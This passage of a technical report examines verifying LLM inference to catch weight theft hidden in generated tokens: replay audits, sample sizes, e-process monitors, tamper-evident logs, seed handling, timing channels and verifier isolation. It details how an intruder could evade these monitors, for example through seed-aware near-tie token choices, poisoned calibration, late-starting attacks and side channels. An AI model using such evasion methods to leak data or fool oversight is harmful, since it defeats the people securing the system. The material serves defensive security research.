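Theorem 5.1 has the same weakness. Its upper limit on the thief's chance of success is about 2^(ℓr) / 2ⁿ, where ℓ is the number of output tokens, r is the number of bits that can leak per token, and n is the key length in bits. For a 256-bit key and r = 0.08, this limit is negligible for a single 500-token answer but reaches 1 at 3,200 tokens, where the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

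A stricter threshold cannot solve the problem. Suppose one account receives a million tokens a day and the company wants a 256-bit key to take at least a year to leak. The leak rate would have to be below 0.0000007 bits per token, which is more than 100,000 times lower than the headline result. The key would still leak within a day at 0.0003 bits per token, the rate in the corrected version of Theorem 5.2.

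Sampling makes small secrets even harder to protect. A company that checks one answer in 10,000 will most likely check none of the seven answers that carry a key. Stealing the weights takes so many answers that the company is bound to check many of them. The practical remedy is to keep keys and passwords off the inference servers. Customers' prompts have to be on the servers for the model to process them, so a company can only limit how many each server handles and how long it keeps them.

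## How many answers to check, and when to raise an alarm

A company can catch a thief by replaying a random sample of answers. The number it needs to check depends on the share of answers that carry hidden data, and hardly at all on the total number served.

### Drawing a tampered answer

Suppose a thief tampers with a fraction p of all answers and the company checks n of them at random. Each check misses the tampered answers with probability 1 − p, so all n checks miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of drawing at least one, that probability must be at most 1%:

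(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p)

If the thief tampers with 1% of answers, this gives 4.605 / 0.01005, or 458.2, so the company needs 459 checks. Rinberg and colleagues round this to 460. If the thief tampers with only 0.1%, the company needs about ten times as many checks.

One tampered answer may not be enough evidence. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that the company needs to check 12,460 answers to draw at least 100 tampered ones with 99% confidence. That sample would include about 125 tampered answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so fewer than 100 would be unusual. A service that sends 1 TB a day in 2 KB answers sends 500 million answers a day, and 12,460 is about one in 40,000 of them.

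A thief cannot avoid the sample by going slowly if the company always checks the same share of traffic. Even a thief who compressed a 1 TB model 16-fold and used all 17 bits of every token would need to tamper with 59 million answers of 500 tokens each. If the company checks one in every 10,000 answers, about 5,900 of the tampered answers will be in the sample, whether the theft takes a week or a year. A thief who hides less in each answer has to tamper with more answers, so the company checks more of them.

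Rinberg and colleagues also hope that random checks will deter theft. They compare the audit to the panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could look into any cell without the prisoners knowing which. Random checks can deter a thief only if the thief cannot predict which answers will be checked, cannot take everything in one go, and has something to lose if caught. Verified customer accounts help meet the last condition, but an accomplice who uses false identities or works for a foreign government has much less to fear.

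### Recognising it

The figure of 460 checks is right only if replay detects every tampered answer it checks. If it detects only one in ten, the company needs about 4,600 checks to catch one, because the p in the formula falls from 1% to 0.1%. If replay cannot detect a particular kind of tampering, no number of checks is enough.

Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, gives an example from a different kind of replay, in which the checker had no seed. The checker asked the model the same question up to five times and measured how far the submitted answer was in meaning from the new ones. It accepted the submitted answer if the median distance was at most 0.608. Honest answers were typically only 0.088 away.

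When a dishonest operator submitted a confident but false answer, the checker accepted it in 26 of 29 trials with one re-run and in 27 of 29 with five. One false answer swapped the order and dates of two Civil War battles, but its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115. The extra re-runs made the distance estimates more precise, but the distances were already below the limit.

Alimoğlu then set a separate limit for each question, based on how much its re-runs differed from each other. With the same five re-runs, this caught 19 of the 29 false answers and accepted all 15 honest ones. With only three re-runs, it wrongly rejected 3 of the 15. These are small samples from one researcher, and comparing meanings is much cruder than comparing seeded tokens. But a token audit can have the same problem if its threshold is too loose.

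### False alarms add up

A threshold that is too strict flags too many honest answers. At the headline false-alarm rate of 0.01% of honest tokens, about 4.9% of honest 500-token answers contain at least one false alarm, so a company that checks 50,000 answers a day would have to investigate about 2,400 honest ones.

If 1% of answers are tampered with, a sample of 460 would contain about 5 tampered answers, and the test would also flag about 22 honest ones by mistake. Even if the test caught every tampered answer, the share of flagged answers would rise only from 4.9% to 5.8%. By a standard calculation, the company would need about 12,000 checks to detect that rise with a 1% risk of a false alarm and a 1% risk of missing the theft.

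The problem gets worse when a company watches the same account or machine for a long time. If a single flagged answer raises the alarm, half of all honest accounts will trigger it within 14 checked answers, and 99% within 92. A lower false-positive rate only postpones this. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 1% over 250 answers of 500 tokens, the company could allow about 8 false alarms per 100 million tokens. Confirming such a low rate would take tens of millions of honest tokens, and the original experiment had at most 250,000 per model.

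Ordinary statistical tests have the same weakness when repeated. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate is fine for one decision. But if the company runs it on new data every day and acts on the first positive result, an honest machine has a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵).

### Which answers to pool

The company therefore has to combine evidence from many answers before it acts. Rinberg and colleagues borrow a procedure from batch steganalysis, the search for hidden messages across many files. The procedure is to score each token, pool the scores, and flag any pool whose total is too high. They supply the scores but leave the choice of pool to each company.

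Suppose a service has 1,000 equally busy accounts on 100 equally busy chips, and every account uses every chip. The table shows what share of the answers in each affected pool would be tampered with under three attacks.

| Where the thief tampers | One account's answers for a day | One chip's answers for a day | All answers in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, all day | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
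| One chip, all day | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Every answer, for one hour a day | 4.2% | 4.2% | 100% |

Each attack is easy to detect in one kind of pool and almost undetectable in the other two. A company can keep several kinds of pool at once, but each extra test raises the risk of a false alarm, so every test needs a stricter limit.

The way a company summarises the scores also affects which attacks it can detect. An average can hide a few very suspicious tokens among thousands of ordinary ones. The 90th percentile misses any attack that affects fewer than 10% of tokens. The maximum detects a single extreme token, but outliers in honest answers also raise it. Rinberg and colleagues mention a thief who uses only the first token of many users' answers. Averaging over 500 tokens would dilute that signal 500-fold, while pooling the first tokens from many users would preserve it.

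Small pools also collect checks slowly. If an account receives 200 answers a day and the company checks one in 10,000, it checks that account about once every 50 days, and 14 checks take almost two years. But if the service spreads its 500 million daily answers over 10,000 chips, each chip gets about five checks a day and reaches 14 in three days. An account this small poses little threat to the weights, since it could receive only about 1 KB of hidden data a day at 0.08 bits per token. However, a thief with thousands of such accounts could evade any test applied to one account at a time.

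### A monitor that can run indefinitely

In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed pooling evidence with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's winnings. This method limits false alarms no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

A gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the server is misbehaving cannot expect to gain if the server is honest, because the odds are then fair or slightly unfavourable. With an honest server, the chance that the $1 ever grows to $200 is at most 1 in 200, no matter how many bets the gambler makes. This follows from a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the gambler reaches $200, either something very unlikely has happened or the server is not honest.

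The monitor applies this idea to replayed answers as follows:

1. Define seven yes/no events for an answer. Each event occurs if the answer contains at least one mismatch at or above a certain seeded margin, the gap between the two leading totals. The lowest limit is zero, so any mismatch counts. A set of 125 honest answers determines the other six limits, which range from 0.05 to 2.30 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.
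2. Replay another 125 honest answers and count how many trigger each event. Use these counts to calculate a cautious upper limit, q, for the honest rate of each event.
3. Start a separate evidence score of 1 for each event.
4. After each complete answer, raise the scores for events that occurred more often than expected and lower the others, using the formula below.
5. Average the seven scores, and raise an alarm if the average reaches 200.

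The formula multiplies each score by:

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before it sees the answer:

λ = (r − q) / (q × (1 − q)), but never below 0 or above 0.5 / q

Here r is the monitor's estimate of the event's rate so far. For the j-th answer, r = (S + ½) / j, where S is the number of earlier answers that triggered the event. If the event has been no more common than q, the bet is zero and the score stays the same.

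Suppose q is 10% for one event. Before the first answer, r is 0.5 and λ is 4.44. If the event occurs, the score rises to 5. The next bet reaches its maximum of 5, so each further occurrence multiplies the score by 5.5, to 27.5, 151, 832 and then 4,575. After five occurrences in a row, this score alone brings the average of all seven above 200. If the event never occurs, the score falls to 0.42 over the first four answers and then stays there.

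Rare events are much stronger evidence than common ones. When q is 90%, the same formula multiplies the score by at most 1.06. Honest answers often contain a mismatch, so the monitor does not simply record whether an answer contains one.

Because the company averages seven events, it does not have to guess whether the thief will cause many mismatches at near-ties or a few at wide margins. The drawback is small, because any single score that reaches 1,400 sets off the alarm by itself.

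The 1% bound on false alarms is the sum of two 0.5% bounds. The gambling argument limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% if all seven values of q are high enough. The calibration in step 2 leaves at most a 0.5% chance that any of them is too low. Since the monitor treats each answer as a single observation, the 1% bound holds even if mismatches cluster within answers.

### What the monitor caught

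Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models with 250 prompts not used for calibration. For each attack, they made 1,000 streams of 250 answers by drawing at random, with repeats, from the same 250 answers. They did the same with honest answers to those prompts.

The researchers simulated a seed-aware attacker, who can work out which token the seed prescribes, and a seed-blind attacker, who cannot. The seed-blind attacker causes mismatches at wide margins as well as narrow ones, while the seed-aware attacker changes tokens only at near-ties. The researchers tried three limits on how close a near-tie had to be, and looser limits let the attacker hide more data. The last three columns give the leak rate at each limit and the share of streams that set off the alarm.

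| Model | Seed-blind: median answers before alarm | Seed-aware: tight limit | Seed-aware: middle limit | Seed-aware: loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (dense) | 6 | 0.007 bits per token, 0% | 0.018 bits, 46% | 0.036 bits, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 9 | 0.010 bits, 6% | 0.026 bits, 100% | 0.047 bits, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 10 | 0.010 bits, 0% | 0.024 bits, 0% | 0.046 bits, 2% |
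| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 14 | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.017 bits, 0% | 0.030 bits, 0% |

The monitor caught every seed-blind stream on all four models and raised no alarms on honest streams. On the dense models, it also caught the seed-aware attacker at the highest leak rate. On Qwen3-32B, catching this attacker took a median of 30 answers at the highest leak rate and 85 at the middle rate.

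The check missed almost every seed-aware attack on the two mixture-of-experts models. Honest answers from these models have more mismatches at wide margins, so the calibrated limits are higher and the attacker's changes do not exceed them.

The poor results matter more for security than the good ones, because an intruder who controls an ordinary inference server can see the seed. An attacker is seed-blind only if the company keeps the random numbers away from the compromised software, for example by having a separate machine pick the tokens.

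For comparison, the researchers applied Rinberg and colleagues' three token classes with a hard rule that raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. The rule raised alarms on 98% to 100% of honest streams and on none of the seed-blind attacks, whose tokens all ranked too high to count as dangerous. The false alarms occurred because honest sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token, which triggers the rule if the replay produces a different token at that point.

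This is a weak version of the earlier method, because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed acting on a single token. A limit on the number of suspicious tokens would probably have done much better, since the seed-blind attacks produced many of them. The comparison does show that the token classes are of little use without a rule for pooling results across tokens.

### Where the guarantee stops

The monitor comes from a short workshop paper with small tests. It raised no false alarms, which is encouraging but does not confirm the 1% bound, because each model's 1,000 honest streams reuse the same 250 answers.

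In the simulated attacks, the thief also tampered with every answer from the start of the stream. A thief who tampers with only 1% of answers would be much harder to catch. With 125 calibration answers, q cannot be lower than 5.6%, even for an event that none of those answers triggered. If only 1% of answers are tampered with and each one triggers such an event, the event's rate stays far below 5.6%, so the monitor will alarm no more often than on honest traffic, however many answers it checks. The company could draw a tampered answer in its first 460 checks and still never raise an alarm.

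A larger calibration set would reduce this problem. If 20% of 125 honest answers trigger an event, q is about 33%, so a thief who raises the true rate to 25% goes unnoticed. With 12,500 honest answers, q would be about 21%, and the same attack would eventually set off the alarm. The paper does not report these figures, but they follow from its formula. A large company could easily collect that many answers, but it would have to know they were honest. It could also pool answers so that an attack makes up a larger share of at least one pool.

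The monitor also takes longer to detect an attack that starts late, because the estimate r covers the whole history of the stream and a long honest record holds it down. Suppose q is 10% and 5% of the first 1,000 answers triggered the event. If the thief then makes every answer trigger it, r stays below 10% for about 55 more answers, and the monitor does not bet during that time. After 100,000 honest answers at the same 5% rate, the delay is about 5,500 answers. The company could restart the monitor regularly, but each restart would add another 0.5% risk of a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues mention earlier work on detecting changes with restarted e-processes, but they did not test restarting the monitor.

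The guarantee also depends on customers asking the same mix of questions as during calibration. New customers who want fiction could cause more close choices, and therefore more mismatches, even on an honest server. Changes to the model, chips or software have similar effects. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest recalibrating after such changes, or calibrating separately for different kinds of prompt.

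Calibration requires a period when the company knows that the server has not been compromised. If the intruder is already present, calibration will set the monitor to treat the theft as normal. Every recalibration after a software update carries the same risk.

The 1% bound applies to one stream, so a company that ran a separate monitor for each of a million accounts could get thousands of false alarms. Raising the alarm level from 200 to 200 million would bring the combined bound for all the accounts back to 1%, as long as one calibration is valid for all of them. Because the evidence grows by multiplication, reaching the higher level would take only about 3.6 times as many answers if the growth were steady. But accounts differ in what they ask for, so a single calibration probably would not suit them all.

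Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues plan to replace the yes/no events with the fixed-seed likelihood score itself. These events don't reflect how many mismatches an answer contains, and a continuous score could use that information to catch slower leaks.

### A separate test for a single decision

A companion paper by the same three researchers, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, is due to appear at an IEEE workshop in Sendai, Japan, held from 7 to 11 December 2026. Conformal methods judge a new score by its rank among scores from known honest examples. If only 4 of 999 honest answers score at least as badly as the new one, its p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.5%. This works whatever the shape of the noise, as long as the new answer comes from the same mix as the honest ones.

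According to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the companion paper extends token scoring by grouping tokens by entropy (how unpredictable the text is at that point) and setting each group's threshold so that all groups have the same rate of false alarms. With one threshold for all text, a customer who asks for stories would probably set off more false alarms than one who asks for arithmetic.

The second addition is a test of a whole answer. Its error rate holds for a single test whose timing the company has fixed in advance, whereas the e-process allows a decision after every answer. The answer test would therefore suit an inline gate or a one-off investigation better than continuous monitoring. A gate that used it on every answer would still refuse honest answers at the chosen error rate.

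### After an alarm

An alarm from pooled evidence identifies an account, a machine or a period, but not necessarily which answers were tampered with. A sensible first response is to replay more logged answers from that pool, using ones the monitor has not yet checked so that they provide a fresh test. Customers won't notice the replay. If the excess of mismatches disappears, the alarm was probably false. If it continues, something is probably wrong, although a problem that appears on every machine right after an update is more likely to be a bug than theft.

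Slowing the affected accounts during the investigation slows a real thief in proportion, while an honest customer keeps some service. Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining this limit with identity checks, since a thief could otherwise get around it by opening more accounts.

Quarantining a suspicious machine is easier to justify on weak evidence than suspending a customer, because other machines can take over the work. Quarantine is less useful if the intruder controls the whole fleet, because the replacement machine is compromised too.

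If an inline gate makes the model regenerate failed answers, a false-alarm rate of 4.9% per answer would add only about 5% to the text generated, although the affected customers would wait longer. The new attempt should run on a different machine. If the server is allowed up to eight attempts with different seeds, an intruder who deliberately fails checks can choose which of eight valid answers the customer gets, which can leak up to 3 bits. This is small compared with the 40 bits that a 500-token answer could already leak at 0.08 bits per token, but it would matter on a system with almost no other leakage.

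Rinberg and colleagues also want staff to hear appeals from customers. They describe a detection as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a compromise. This caution is necessary because such crimes are rare. If one account in a million belongs to a thief and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 10,000 innocent customers come under suspicion for each thief.

Once the evidence points to a real intrusion, the company has to treat it as a security incident. The recommended steps are to freeze the affected accounts and keys, isolate servers and storage, save the logs, work out what the intruder reached, and replace any credentials that may have leaked. Saving the logs early is important because they may be the only record of what data left.

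Rinberg and colleagues propose counting suspicious tokens under changing pseudonyms, which protects customers' privacy but also helps a patient thief. If the limit is 50 suspicious tokens a day and every count restarts at midnight, an accomplice who receives 49 a day never comes up for review. The e-process needs records that last longer, but for each account it has to keep only the seven evidence scores, the seven event counts and the number of answers checked, not the text. The verification server could transfer these numbers to each new pseudonym, so that evidence could build up over months without anyone opening the conversations. The company would have to protect the link between old and new pseudonyms, because anyone who obtained it could follow a customer from one period to the next.

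## What must be trusted about the log, the selection and the seed

An intruder who can falsify the log, predict which records the company will check, or control the random numbers can get data out without producing a suspicious score.

### Who writes the log

The log has to contain exactly what was sent. The false record described earlier violates this requirement because it shows an honest answer while the customer receives a different one. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that answers could be sent without being logged, and that an intruder could later delete or change correct records.

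In their design the API server writes the log, so the company has to trust that server instead of the inference server. That is an improvement, but the API server deals with outside customers and probably runs a lot of code, which exposes it to attack. If an intruder controls both machines, the log can't be trusted.

Even an honest API server should write each record before it sends the answer, because a well-timed crash could otherwise leave an answer unlogged. It should also turn the tokens into text itself. If the inference server supplied the tokens for the log and the text for the customer separately, the two might not match.

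A simpler device could keep the log instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap that computes a hash of all traffic entering and leaving an AI data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if even one character of the data changes. The inspector stores the hashes and can later challenge any of them. The operator must then supply the original data to a secure cluster, which replays it without showing it to the inspector.

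The proposal is meant for inspectors who do not trust the operator, but a company could use a similar tap to protect itself from an intruder. Customer connections are normally encrypted, so a tap outside the API server would record unreadable data. A tap between the API server and the inference server would record plain text but miss any changes made after that point. A tap also records only traffic on the cables it is attached to, and the proposal leaves open how to keep hidden transmitters out of the building.

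*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps that log only random samples of the data going into and out of AI chips or servers. This saves storage, but after an alarm the company could not replay more answers from the suspicious account, because it would not have kept them.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and ledgers

Once a record is correct, the company has to keep it that way. One method is a hash commitment, in which the company computes the record's hash and stores it somewhere the intruder cannot reach. If someone changes the record later, its hash no longer matches the stored one.

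A Merkle tree does this for many records at once. Suppose there are four records, A, B, C and D. The company hashes each record, hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same with C's and D's, and then hashes those two results into a single root. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that B is in the tree, the company needs to supply only the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D, because anyone with B can use them to recompute the root. For 500 million records, the proof takes 29 hashes, or 928 bytes at 32 bytes each.

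Rinberg and colleagues suggest two such trees. An inference ledger has one entry for each answer, and a model ledger has one for each released version of the model. The logging device signs the hashes with a private key that no other machine has. Other systems keep copies of the hashes they have seen and regularly check that these are still in the ledgers. An intruder would then have to break into many systems at the same time to change past entries.

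They also suggest that the inference server check everything it loads against the ledgers. That would catch accidents, but an intruder who controls the inference server can skip the check, so the verification server has to make the same check.

New records constantly change the root, so the company needs to know that each new tree still contains the old one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log in the style of Certificate Transparency, the system of public records for website certificates. Such a log can prove that a new version only adds entries to an earlier one, so the company can detect any deletion or change.

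Each hash should cover the whole record. If the company hashed prompts and answers separately, an intruder might be able to pair an answer with a different prompt. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) applies this rule to providers who might secretly swap models. With each answer, the provider publishes a root that ties together the input, the output, the model's identity and a one-time number. It does this before the checker asks for details, so it cannot choose more convenient ones later.

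The provider can also give the customer a receipt. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing model providers, the server returns a commitment to its logits with every answer. The server keeps about 1 KB of data per token, which it can delete if the customer does not request an audit within a set time. Receipts protect honest customers from a provider that alters its records. They do little against weight theft, because the customer who receives the stolen data is an accomplice and will not complain.

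If the API server logs the wrong answer, the Merkle tree will commit to that answer without revealing the error. Hashing a record also doesn't prevent its loss, so the company needs backups and should treat a missing record as a failed check.

### A working model ledger

*How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes a system that works like an entry in a model ledger. Tinfoil is a company that runs models in secure hardware enclaves, which are protected areas of a machine. The hardware can sign a report of the software the enclave started with, a process called attestation. The report alone does not cover the model, because the server loads the weights from disk after the enclave has started.

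Tinfoil solves this by dividing the weights into 4 KB blocks, building a Merkle tree over them, and including the expected root in the enclave's start-up settings, which the report does cover. A 32-byte root can stand for 140 GB of weights. The standard Linux component dm-verity checks every block against the root as the server reads it. If a block does not match, the server gets an error instead of the data.

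The hashes make the files about 0.8% larger. In Tinfoil's tests, preparing the 554 GB model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and loading models from a fast disk took about 80% longer. The checks do not slow down the answers, because they stop once the weights are in the chip's memory. For the same reason, the system cannot detect whether someone later changes the weights in memory or replaces the chosen tokens. It can confirm that a server loaded the right model, but checking what the server did with the model still requires replay.

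A company can use this method without publishing its weights. The root identifies a private model, and a customer can confirm that the root has not changed since last week.

### Pairing each answer with a request

Rinberg and colleagues use the term "one-in-one-out" for the rule that every answer must match an incoming request. Without this rule, the verification server would have no prompt to replay.

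The API server should do more than count messages in both directions. It should number each request, accept one answer per number and discard any others. It should also write its own error messages, usage figures and other technical data, because any free text it passes on from the inference server in these fields leaves without a replay.

The API server must log the prompt before the inference server sees it. If the inference server could supply the prompt later, an intruder could send out hidden data and then log a prompt asking the model to repeat exactly that text. The trusted model would also repeat it, so the replay would match.

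A similar weakness exists in services that add material to the customer's prompt, such as search results, stored files or the output of other programs. If an intruder controls a machine that supplies this material, secret data could enter the prompt, and an honest model might quote it. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme does not cover a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour, and honest quotation looks much the same to the checker. The log should therefore show which machine supplied each part of the prompt, and those machines should have no access to the weights.

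### Choosing records in secret

Random checks work only if an intruder can't predict them. An intruder can predict them if the company lets each record's contents determine whether it gets checked. For example, the company could check every record whose hash, read as a number, ends in 0000. This selects about one record in 10,000, and anyone can confirm that the company followed the rule. But an intruder can compute the hash before sending an answer and tamper only when the record will escape the check.

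*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) examines this weakness in a system where an operator has to prove that randomly selected pieces of a model's computation are correct. In its set-up for a model with 70 billion parameters, the audit selects each piece with a probability of 1.86%. If the selection depended only on the operator's own sealed record, an operator with one false piece would need an average of 1.019 attempts to find a record whose audit missed that piece. With two false pieces, the average would be 1.038. An audit that checks one answer in 10,000 would be even easier to avoid.

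The paper's remedy is to seal the record before choosing the sample with a random beacon, an outside source of numbers that nobody can predict. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for networks of machines whose operators do not trust each other, also selects its sample only after all the commitments are public. It uses a verifiable random function, which lets someone with a secret key produce a random number and prove that they computed it correctly.

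A company that audits itself does not have to convince outsiders, so it can choose records by drawing random numbers on a protected machine. Rinberg and colleagues think drawing them inside a trusted execution environment (an enclave) is almost certainly sufficient. They refer readers to a later appendix for details, but that appendix covers the seeds used to choose tokens, not how to choose records.

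The company should keep the selection secret even after the draw. An intruder can no longer change a sealed record, but if they see which records the company has checked, they can estimate how much evidence it has and pause before it raises an alarm. Requests to the log could reveal which records were checked, so the verification server should download records in large batches and choose among them privately.

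Technical failures can also bias a random draw. If the verification server skips answers too long for its memory, a thief who discovers this will use only long answers. The company should count skipped records and investigate them if one account or machine produces too many.

### How a seed can carry data

An intruder who can choose the seed can choose among correct answers, and that choice can carry data without causing a mismatch. In the earlier toy example, u = 0.70 selects the second token. To get the first token instead, the intruder needs a seed that gives a u below 0.665, which about two in three seeds do.

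Choosing a long text this way is much harder, because a choice among N attempts carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A million attempts give about 20 bits. At 0.72 bits per token, a typical 500-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B has a probability of about one in 2³⁶⁰, so no server could try enough seeds to produce a particular text of that length.

Retries matter more for short answers. At the headline rate, a 20-token answer can leak only 1.6 bits. Allowing 16 attempts can add up to 4 bits, which would more than triple the total.

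The leak is far worse if the intruder can set the random number for each token separately. They could write any plausible text and then log random numbers that would produce it. The replay would match, and the leak could reach the full 0.72 bits per token, nine times the headline rate. To prevent this, the verification server must compute all the random numbers from one logged seed using a fixed formula and never accept a list of numbers from the inference server.

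If the inference server chooses a 64-bit seed and the service shows it to the customer, the seed can also carry 64 bits of stolen data with every answer.

Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted cryptographic generator to create the seed and tie it to one request. The simplest place for the generator is the API server, which can log the seed before passing it on. The API server should also create and count the seeds for any retries. If an answer fails because of numerical noise, retrying with the original seed gives an intruder almost no extra choice.

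### Making seeds harder to exploit

Even when the seed is trusted, an intruder on the inference server can use it to work out which token is expected at each position. Rinberg and colleagues describe several measures that restrict what the intruder or an accomplice can do with this information. In the table, H is a secure hash function, σ is the seed, K is a secret key, and x is the prompt and all the tokens so far.

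| Measure | Source of the random numbers | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Long seed | σ | Trying every seed in advance |
| Keyed expansion | H(K, σ) | Predicting the tokens from the seed without the key |
| Expansion that depends on earlier tokens | H(K, σ, x) | Working out all the random numbers before writing the answer |
| First expansion on the API server | σ′ = H(K, σ), then H(K, σ′, x) | Sending the seed to an accomplice, because σ′ is too long to fit in the answer |
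| Key kept outside the inference server | H(K, σ, x), released one token at a time | Looking ahead or trying alternatives |

Keyed expansion mainly keeps outsiders from predicting tokens. If the inference server holds the key, an intruder on that server can use it and could leak it within a few answers. The hash function must also be cryptographically secure. According to Karvonen and colleagues, vLLM draws its random numbers from PyTorch's standard generator, which is not designed to resist attackers.

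Making the random numbers depend on earlier tokens does not complicate the replay, because the verification server has the whole served answer and can still compute the numbers for every position at once.

The formulas for the first expansion on the API server use the same key in both steps. Using two keys and giving the inference server only the second would be safer. With a single key, an accomplice who knew σ and obtained K from the intruder could compute σ′ without anyone having to send it.

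Keeping the key outside the inference server, as Theorem 5.2 requires, gives the strongest protection. The trusted machine that holds the key must refuse to return to an earlier position in the answer, or an intruder could try several tokens there and see what output follows each. Rinberg and colleagues say that such measures would add little overhead compared with running the model, but they do not report measurements. If each token required a 0.1-millisecond exchange, a 500-token answer would take 50 milliseconds longer. Building the system and keeping it available is probably the greater burden, because the whole service stops if the trusted machine fails.

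### When customers choose the seed

Rinberg and colleagues contradict themselves about who may choose the seed. In their threat model (section 4.2), they assume outside attackers may fully control the seeds, prompts and settings such as temperature. In Appendix E.5, they assume the attacker cannot specify or influence the seed, and they allow customers to change the other settings only within a fixed configuration. In Appendix L, they tell companies not to let users set seeds.

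Theorem 5.1, which limits the leak to ℓr bits for an answer of ℓ tokens at r bits per token, survives if the customer chooses the seed before the intruder decides what to send. But if the intruder can choose the seed after seeing the data, every possible seed adds its own set of acceptable answers. By the theorem's counting argument, the limit for a seed of λ bits becomes:

ℓr + λ bits per answer

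With 500 tokens and r = 0.08, a 64-bit seed raises the limit from 40 to 104 bits. The paper does not give the formula behind these figures. Reaching the limit would usually require an impossible amount of searching, unless the accomplice can see the seed.

Customer-chosen seeds still carry a risk, because an accomplice with a close copy of the model could search in advance for seeds that produce many near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues measured their leak rate with a fixed seed that no attacker had selected, so the rate could be higher for seeds found this way. The limits in Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 do not apply, because they assume the accomplice does not know the seed.

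Karvonen and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, give the opposite advice. They say that customers can verify ordinary answers only if providers let them set a seed for each request. The two recommendations suit different services. Customers can verify only open models, whose weights nobody needs to steal. A company with secret weights therefore gives up little by hiding the real seed.

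Such a company might still want to offer a seed setting, because developers use it to get repeatable results. It could do so as follows:

1. The API server treats the customer's number as an ordinary input. It computes the real seed by hashing that number with a secret key, the account, the prompt and the settings.
2. It logs the customer's number, the real seed and the version of the key, and sends only the real seed to the inference server.
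3. It never shows the real seed to the customer.
4. It limits how often an account can send the same prompt with different numbers.

The same request then gives the same seed each time, so the customer gets repeatable answers as far as numerical noise allows. The accomplice can no longer search for useful seeds on their own computer and has to send a request for each attempt. But repetition lets an intruder reveal the real seed over several answers. A company that offers this setting should therefore assume that the accomplice knows the seed and rely only on Theorem 5.1.

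### Timing, length and errors

Replay does not detect signals in how or when an answer arrives, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude these side channels from their threat model. An outsider could learn something about the computation from delays, even without an accomplice inside.

An intruder inside could send more data through timing than through the text. If a server could signal one bit by sending each token slightly early or late, a 500-token answer would carry 500 bits, more than 12 times the 40 bits its text would carry at the headline rate. Irregular network delays would reduce this. The API server can reduce it much further by collecting the tokens and releasing them at fixed intervals, though the customer would still see when a block is missing. If the API server holds the answer until it is complete, only the total time can still carry data.

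The number of tokens can be partly checked. Models end an answer with a special token, and if the log includes that token, the replay can show whether the model would have stopped there. The log does not record how the text is divided into network packets, so the API server should decide that. Padding answers to standard sizes hides small differences in length, but a choice among eight sizes can still carry 3 bits.

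A server can also signal by answering some requests and returning errors for others. Each request can carry up to one bit, and the failed ones leave no text to replay. At 500 million requests a day, this is at most 62.5 MB, so stealing 1 TB would take about 44 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only 256 requests. The company can watch for accounts with unusually many errors and have the API server send failed requests to another machine, so that the customer sees a short delay instead of an error.

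## Isolating the verification server

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verification server runs its code faithfully and that nobody can use it to steal the weights it holds. An intruder who has taken over the serving machines has good reason to attack the verifier too. They could alter it to report every tampered answer as clean, or they could steal the weights from it. Rinberg and colleagues call protecting the verifier from this intruder one of the design's core challenges.

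The intruder would most likely get in through something the two systems share. If the same administrator accounts work on both, one stolen password may be enough. If one build system supplies software to both, the intruder can add malicious code to the next update. The intruder could also exploit a flaw in a shared driver on both machines. The log is another possible route, because the verifier has to read records whose text the intruder may have written, and a malformed record can let the intruder take control of a carelessly written program.

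A company can plant records with known mismatches to test whether the verifier still works. This would reveal a verifier that has broken down or passes everything, but it would miss a careful intruder, who knows which answers carry stolen data and can make the verifier ignore mismatches only in those.

### Why the verifier is easier to protect

The verifier's own code can be short enough for a few people to review completely, because it does not have to batch requests, reuse stored results or stream text to customers.

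Since no customer is waiting for the verifier's output, the company can shut the verifier down to install a security update. It can also restart the verifier from a clean, read-only copy before each batch, which removes malicious code that exists only in memory. New records stay in the log until the verifier is running again.

The verifier also needs to send very little data. Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking all its outbound traffic except the verdict. If it checks 50,000 answers a day and sends one bit for each, its output is 6.25 KB a day. At that rate, leaking 1 TB of weights would take about 440,000 years, or 27,000 years after 16-fold compression. Using the verdicts to leak compressed weights would also flag about half of all answers, which staff would notice.

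More detailed reports weaken this protection. If the verifier sent a 4-byte score for every token of those 50,000 answers, at 500 tokens each, it would send 100 MB a day, enough to leak the compressed weights in 625 days. The verifier can instead send only the ID numbers of suspicious records and let investigators look them up in the log. Even one bit per answer could leak a 256-bit key in under eight minutes, so the verifier should not hold keys that open other systems.

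### Access controls and containers

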